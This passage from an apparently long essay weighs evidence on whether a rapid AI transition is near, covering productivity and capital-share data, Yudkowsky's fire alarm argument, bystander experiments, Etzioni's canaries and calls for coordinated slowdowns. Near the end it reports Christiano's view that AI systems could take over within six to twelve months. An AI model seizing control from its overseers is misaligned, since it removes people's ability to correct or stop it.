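The most doubtful step is extending the trends in a straight line. One of Nordhaus's simulations assumes that capital becomes 10% more effective each year and that the elasticity of substitution, the quantity behind the first test, is 1.25. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's has to rise sixfold, from 40:60 to 80:20. With that elasticity, the ratio grows only as the fifth root of effective capital per worker, so effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 6⁵,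 or about 7,800. That takes 94 years at 10% a year and 22 years at 50%. Computing power for AI is growing faster than 50% a year, but it is a small part of all capital, and the date depends on how long it stays small.

A forum discussion of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, raises a similar complaint, that the tests apply a model with very strong assumptions to a fairly short run of data. One commenter still took them as evidence against a singularity soon, and put the chance of one by 2100 at probably under 50%. That seems a reasonable use of the tests, which are evidence against runaway growth having already begun, but much weaker evidence about whether something could start it later.

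### Use, profits and productivity in late 2026

Adoption figures depend on who answers the survey. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The Census figure counts a corner shop and a large bank equally, while Gallup counts workers, including some whose employers may not know they use AI.

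ChatGPT came out only four years ago, so AI has spread faster than electric motors did. But using AI a few times a year changes very little. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is evidence against rapid diffusion, though not very strong, because the effect could be growing at the companies that already report one without changing that share.

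The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* suggests checking how many people use AI, how much they use it, and how much it helps with each task. The total effect is the product of the three, so it can be small. If half of all workers use AI for a tenth of their time, and it makes that time 30% more productive, output rises by 1.5%. Spread over four years, that is less than 0.4% a year, assuming people make good use of the time they save.

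AI companies' revenue looks much more dramatic, which is one reason forecasters use it to date their milestones. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, but that is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and much of it comes from abroad. Even if customers produced three extra dollars of output for every dollar they spent, the total would be around 1% of GDP.

Measured productivity has improved, but the cause is unclear. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gave the first estimate of that quarter's growth, an annual rate of 3.6%. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Growth over the whole year, which fluctuates less, went from 2.1%, reported in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%. Since the end of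 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that new technology probably doesn't explain most of the recent improvement in US productivity. The pattern across industries looks more like companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic in case demand came back. If so, the improvement should fade once they finish.

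The bureau also reports that workers now receive 52.7% of business output as pay, the lowest share since records began in 1947. That leaves 47.3% for capital, so Nordhaus's test is still positive. At the old rate of increase, capital's share would reach 80% in about 2096, about the same date as before.

Falling employment among young workers may be an early instance of the effect. Using payroll records from 25,000 American firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most AI-exposed occupations and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. The gap between these occupations is much smaller across all ages. AI may not be the main cause of the decline, because a Danish study found a similar pattern among young workers whether or not their employers encouraged AI use, and other researchers attribute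 the decline to remote work.

### What national accounts would miss

Despite these modest figures, people who expect rapid change can reasonably argue that if AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies, the transition could be well under way before it affects the rest of the economy. When METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, business profits were barely moving.

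National accounts are particularly bad at detecting this. Statisticians value a company's in-house research mostly by its cost. If researchers at an AI company became ten times as productive on the same budget, measured output would hardly change until customers bought something better. Measured output can also rise without such a gain, because a new data centre counts as investment as soon as a company builds it, even if it never earns anything.

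Small changes also take years to detect. If productivity growth typically differs from its trend by about 1.3 percentage points in a given year, economists would need about seven years of data to be reasonably sure that the trend had risen by one point. A ten-point rise would be clear after one year, but by then the transition would be obvious without the statistics.

Investment reacts sooner. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match the spending, and calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending shows how much these companies have staked on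 AI, but companies have invested heavily before on forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

The comparison with electricity may also fail, because electricity made workers more productive, whereas sufficiently capable AI could replace them. Nordhaus gives the example of aircraft pilots. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. AI could also take over some of the work that makes diffusion slow, such as designing products and reorganising offices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving to new tasks, but Nordhaus points out that superintelligent machines might automate tasks faster than people could invent them. Hospitals would still have to decide whether to trust AI, so the disagreement is largely about how much of the delay comes from work that AI could do and how much from waiting for people to approve its use.

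However, missing growth can be too easy to excuse. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. But statistics can be evidence for a transformation only if they could also be evidence against it. Nordhaus's test for hidden gains limits this excuse, because better software should at least raise productivity in the banks, shops and factories that use it.

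### Slow diffusion or the start of fast change?

More businesses using AI, somewhat higher productivity and a slowly rising capital share would all fit either view. These observations should separate them better:

| What to watch | If diffusion stays slow | If fast change is starting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research, for a given budget | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising |
| Time from a reliable product to use by half an industry | Stays at many years | Shrinks with each generation of AI |
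| Spending on computing as its price falls | Stays a steady share of the economy | Takes a growing share |
| Labour's share of the cost of electronics, including all suppliers | Stays about the same | Falls steadily |
| Productivity outside software and other digital work | Grows at its usual rate | Speeds up in one industry after another |

Research speed will probably change first, but it can't settle the argument alone, because Kapoor and colleagues could accept that AI research had sped up enormously and still expect hospitals to take decades to change. Researchers could test that expectation directly by measuring how long products take to reach wide use. They would need to start measuring when a product works reliably in the field, because a high benchmark score can come years earlier.

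Spending on computing is already easy to track. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) notes that for decades, computing became much cheaper while its share of the economy stayed roughly constant. If superintelligent AI arrives, that share should grow until AI takes over the economy. If AI transforms only a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, Quiggin expects most of the money invested in data centres to be lost. In late November, Quiggin thought this limited outcome was slightly more plausible. Customer spending is a better measure than total spending, because the total can also rise when investors pay for computing that customers don't yet want.

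The electronics figure is less familiar but may be the most useful of the economic ones. Stanford's researchers trace each dollar spent on electronics back through the suppliers and calculate how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If all of it went to capital, machines would be making machines without paid human labour, which is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI. So far, capital's share is flat or falling slightly. High profits on scarce chips could also raise it, so a forecaster would need to check whether factories are using fewer hours of work per chip.

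Forecasters can also say how large an effect they expect and when. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out three paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The typical American they surveyed expected something in between, with GDP 8% higher and cognitive employment 4% lower by 2030 because of AI. Forecasters could tell the extreme path from the modest one well before 2030, even with ordinary statistics, unless nearly all of the change came at the end.

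The prediction that diffusion will take "decades" also needs a number that could prove it wrong. Those who expect slow diffusion could agree, for example, that they were wrong if American productivity grows by more than 5% a year for three consecutive years before 2035. Those who expect an explosion could agree that they were wrong if AI has been doing most AI research for five years and productivity is still growing by less than 3% a year.

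## Behavioural evidence: whether a reached milestone moves people in time

Both sides of the argument about growth could write down such numbers, see one reached, and still do nothing. A milestone can be good evidence and fail as a warning, because people may not believe it, may not say publicly that they do, or may not manage to act together in time.

### The fire alarm argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for AGI. Most fire alarms are false, so he thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would sit and watch the smoke will get up for the alarm. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without worrying about looking foolish.

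Yudkowsky expects that no AI milestone will move people in time, because they can always reply that the task was easier than it looked, as they rightly did about chess. The impressive tasks that AI masters first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. After each success, nobody will know how many more discoveries AGI needs, so the uncertainty will feel much the same until AGI is very near. Even people at the front of a field can miss how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later.

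Yudkowsky also doubts that experts have any particular warning sign in mind. At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and a score of 80% or 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Within months, the best score on that test rose from 50–60% to about 70%.

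The silence shows only that those experts had no list ready. Someone could still have written one, and forecasters have since written many. But Yudkowsky also predicted that any two people would propose different alarms, and this has held up fairly well. For example, the canaries that Cremer and Whittlestone found in their interviews have little in common with a list that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had published a year earlier.

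### Six minutes in a smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's account of alarms rests on an experiment from 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students sat filling in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, gives the results:

| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
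| Three students | 38% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If each of the three students had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups. Only eight groups were tested and three reported it, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, still well below 98%. The 10% was one student out of ten. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes, "doggedly working" on their questionnaires, according to the original paper, as quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

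It is less clear that the students were afraid of looking foolish. Katja Grace (2021) points out that those who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard a stranger having a seizure were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see how they responded. That delay is easier to explain by people leaving the job to somebody else than by embarrassment.

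Later research makes the effect look smaller. *The Bystander-Effect*, a review that combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants, found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. At that size, a random person who was alone would be more helpful than a random person in a group about 60% of the time. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* adds that in violent situations the presence of other people can make someone more likely to step in. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* describes security-camera footage from three countries in which bystanders intervened in just over 90% of incidents of public aggression.

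But a street fight is obviously dangerous, and one brave person may be able to stop it. In a crowd of 16, at least one person will step in 90% of the time even if each has only a 13% chance of doing so. Signs of an AI transition are more like the smoke, since people can honestly disagree about what they mean, and slowing AI development would take many people acting together. In other ways the experiment is a poor model of how people respond to AI. Its subjects were strangers who had a few minutes to react, while people have had years to read about AI, argue about it and watch some of their colleagues become alarmed.

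We also can't assume that the groups were wrong. There was no fire, so the students who stayed put were correct, though perhaps by luck. Grace suggests that people may be too jumpy when alone, and that being with others may correct this.

### Ignored alarms, and alarms that people build

Grace's main reply to Yudkowsky is that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people whose companions stayed calm didn't leave even though a smoke alarm was also ringing. A fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people in 1979. All of them were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms mostly help people who are asleep or in another part of the building.

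People have also acted on other risks without any single alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their theory in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also started with a few scientists and spread until they held a conference on it at Asilomar in California, though some colleagues opposed them to the end. In this process, one person voices a mild worry, someone else takes it seriously, and each makes it easier for the next to speak. Grace thinks it may be too slow for AI, but sees no reason to assume that nobody can act until there is an alarm.

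These cases show that people can act without an alarm, but not how often they fail to. Grace chose them from memory, and one could compile a separate list of risks that everyone ignored until it was too late.

People decide in advance how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and that everyone must leave when it sounds. Writing a cautious rule before an emergency doesn't make anyone look frightened. In another filmed experiment, people sat through an alarm but left quickly when a person in a high-visibility vest told them to. Grace suggests that an AI company could give someone a similar role, with the authority to halt a project. More generally, people could choose measurable thresholds for AI early and get respected institutions to agree on what to do when AI crosses them.

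Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns events that would convince everyone by themselves, while a built alarm only needs people to accept its rule. Grace even says that the measure behind the alarm needn't be accurate, but accuracy seems to matter more than that, because people who often hear false alarms learn to ignore them, as in Grace's own examples from airports and student halls. If a tenth of the people still responding gave up after each false alarm, fewer than half of the original group would still respond after seven.

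### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, took nearly the opposite view to Yudkowsky's in 2020. He named four developments that would come before human-level AI and called them canaries. If none had happened, there was little to worry about, and when one did there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on red lines. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence…”* reprints the article with objections. This is how the four stand in late 2026:

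| Canary | What Etzioni said would count | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines framing their own learning problems | They identify, frame and shape the problem themselves | Partly |
| Self-driving cars | They drive as well as people | Nearly, in some cities |
| AI doctors | They come close to human doctors across a wide range of tasks and surprises | No |
| Limited Turing tests | An assistant can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Yes, by about 2023 |

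The Turing test canary is the easiest to judge. Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that a trophy didn't fit into a carry-on bag because it was too large, and Alexa couldn't suggest what to do. Any current chatbot can, and can also hold a long conversation about related topics.

Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but Etzioni didn't say whether a car must handle snow and unfamiliar roads to count as driving as well as people do. Radiologists stayed in work because reading scans is only a small part of what a doctor does, and AI doctors face the same obstacle.

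Of the four, Etzioni thought the most interesting was machines framing their own learning problems. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he compared machine learning to the "fishing" of baby penguins, whose parents catch the fish, chew it and drop it into their mouths. People chose the problem, labelled the data and defined success, and the machine only found the statistical patterns. AI agents can now do much of that preparation themselves, but people still usually decide what is worth learning. OpenAI's research intern, for instance, works on tasks that the company's researchers define.

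In that October 2020 interview, Etzioni said that no canary had fallen yet, and that if they did fall, it would mean AI was much closer than people had thought. One has now fallen and another nearly has, so by this rule Etzioni should expect human-level AI sooner than he did in 2020. When GeekWire interviewed him early in 2026, he didn't mention the canaries. He called AI agents "power tools, but still tools" and said that reliability was "still a ways off", because an agent may save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

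Graded tests of office work support his point about reliability. But reliability wasn't on the list in 2020, except perhaps as part of being a good driver or doctor. If it is the ability that matters, it also needs a threshold, such as the share of requests an agent must complete without correction.

### How much time is ample?

A milestone gives useful warning only if the time between it and the transition is longer than the time people take to agree that it matters plus the time they need to prepare. Etzioni estimated none of these. Taking 2023 as the year the Turing test canary fell, the warning looks very different depending on whose forecast is right:

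| Forecast | Date | Years of warning from 2023 | Years left from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 | 4 | 1 |
| Dwarkesh Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | 7 | 4 |
| Ege Erdil: full automation | 2040 | 17 | 14 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert: wide agreement that AGI exists | 2050 | 27 | 24 |

Part of the gap arises because these endpoints are defined differently. But if preparation takes ten years and the transition comes on either of the two earliest dates, it was already too late to start preparing when the canary fell. The two latest dates still leave enough time to start now. The claim that there is ample time therefore depends on how far away the transition is, which the canaries were supposed to indicate.

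The canaries that give the strongest evidence of the transition may also appear last. An AI system that chose its own learning problems well would be doing much of an AI researcher's job, so the transition might follow within months. AI doctors could arrive after the transition if hospitals and regulators move slowly. The *Response* objects that when such abilities appear, human-level AI will probably be close, and that preparing for it could take many years. It compares Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only once a local outbreak has started to spread.

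### The same results, different dates

On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

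This came a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a run of earlier results had already been enough to prompt it. Other news may have helped. Mowshowitz reports that many people were rethinking their predicted dates at the time because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its predicted date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

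Ege Erdil had seen the same results and kept a much later date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, which fits his long-standing view that benchmarks are weak evidence of progress towards AGI. He also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert, so he takes the early dates seriously but thinks they are less likely than Patel does.

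Patel's change of mind also shows how hard it is to predict what will persuade someone. For a year and a half, Patel had argued that AI models were less useful at work because they lacked basic abilities to learn. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that view and thinks it totally wrong to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can do all office work. Progress elsewhere changed Patel's forecast even though models still lacked those learning abilities.

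One objection came from a reader called Jim, who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Both can be right about what they have seen, because a proof is easy to check and most office work isn't. But a theorem is weak evidence about Jim's job, and his job may be equally weak evidence of how fast AI research is going.

Yudkowsky's argument was partly right, since disagreement has lasted as he expected. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) made a sceptic's case in September, and Mowshowitz found many sceptics even after METR's report. Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis a canary, but it hasn't worked as an alarm because others don't accept that reading.

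Yudkowsky was less clearly right about embarrassment. He thought that even a forecast of AGI within ten years might become respectable only very shortly before AGI arrived. People now predict superintelligence within a few years under their own names, and Defense One, a military news site, ran Croxton's article under a headline saying it could arrive next year. So either AGI is very close or Yudkowsky overestimated how long embarrassment would keep people quiet.

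### From changed minds to joint action

Changing one's own forecast is easier than getting anyone to act on it. In 2023, a milestone helped move the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio from forecasting to action. *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* explains his decision to sign an open letter calling for a slowdown in building systems more powerful than GPT-4. He mentions that such systems could now pass for people in conversation, and that progress had been unexpectedly fast. He probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. Bengio didn't wait for a formal result, since the controlled test in which GPT-4.5 fooled most of its questioners came two years later.

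The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, called for a pause again. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

People who disagree about dates could still agree on some precautions. A precaution that would certainly prevent a loss is worth taking at a 50% risk if the loss is more than twice the precaution's cost, and at a 20% risk if the loss is more than five times the cost. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, as Erdil does, and someone who puts it at 50% would therefore disagree only about precautions for which the loss is between two and five times the cost. They might also disagree about whether very fast automation would be a loss at all, which no milestone can settle.

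Even people who agree on the danger can fail to act, because each may be willing to act only if others do. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, one of ten AI companies will slow down whatever happens, another will slow down if one company already has, the next if two have, and so on up to nine. All ten slow down. But if the company that was waiting for one other decides to wait for two, the first company slows down alone, although nine of the ten are as willing as before.

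A new milestone could start such a chain by making one company slightly more willing to act, or it could persuade nearly everyone and still change nothing, so it is hard to judge from public behaviour how many people a milestone has convinced. This also gives people inside the companies a reason to look for someone who can move all the companies at once, the role Grace gives to somebody in a high-visibility vest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that in 2026 about 1,337 employees, including senior staff from all the major Western AI companies, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.
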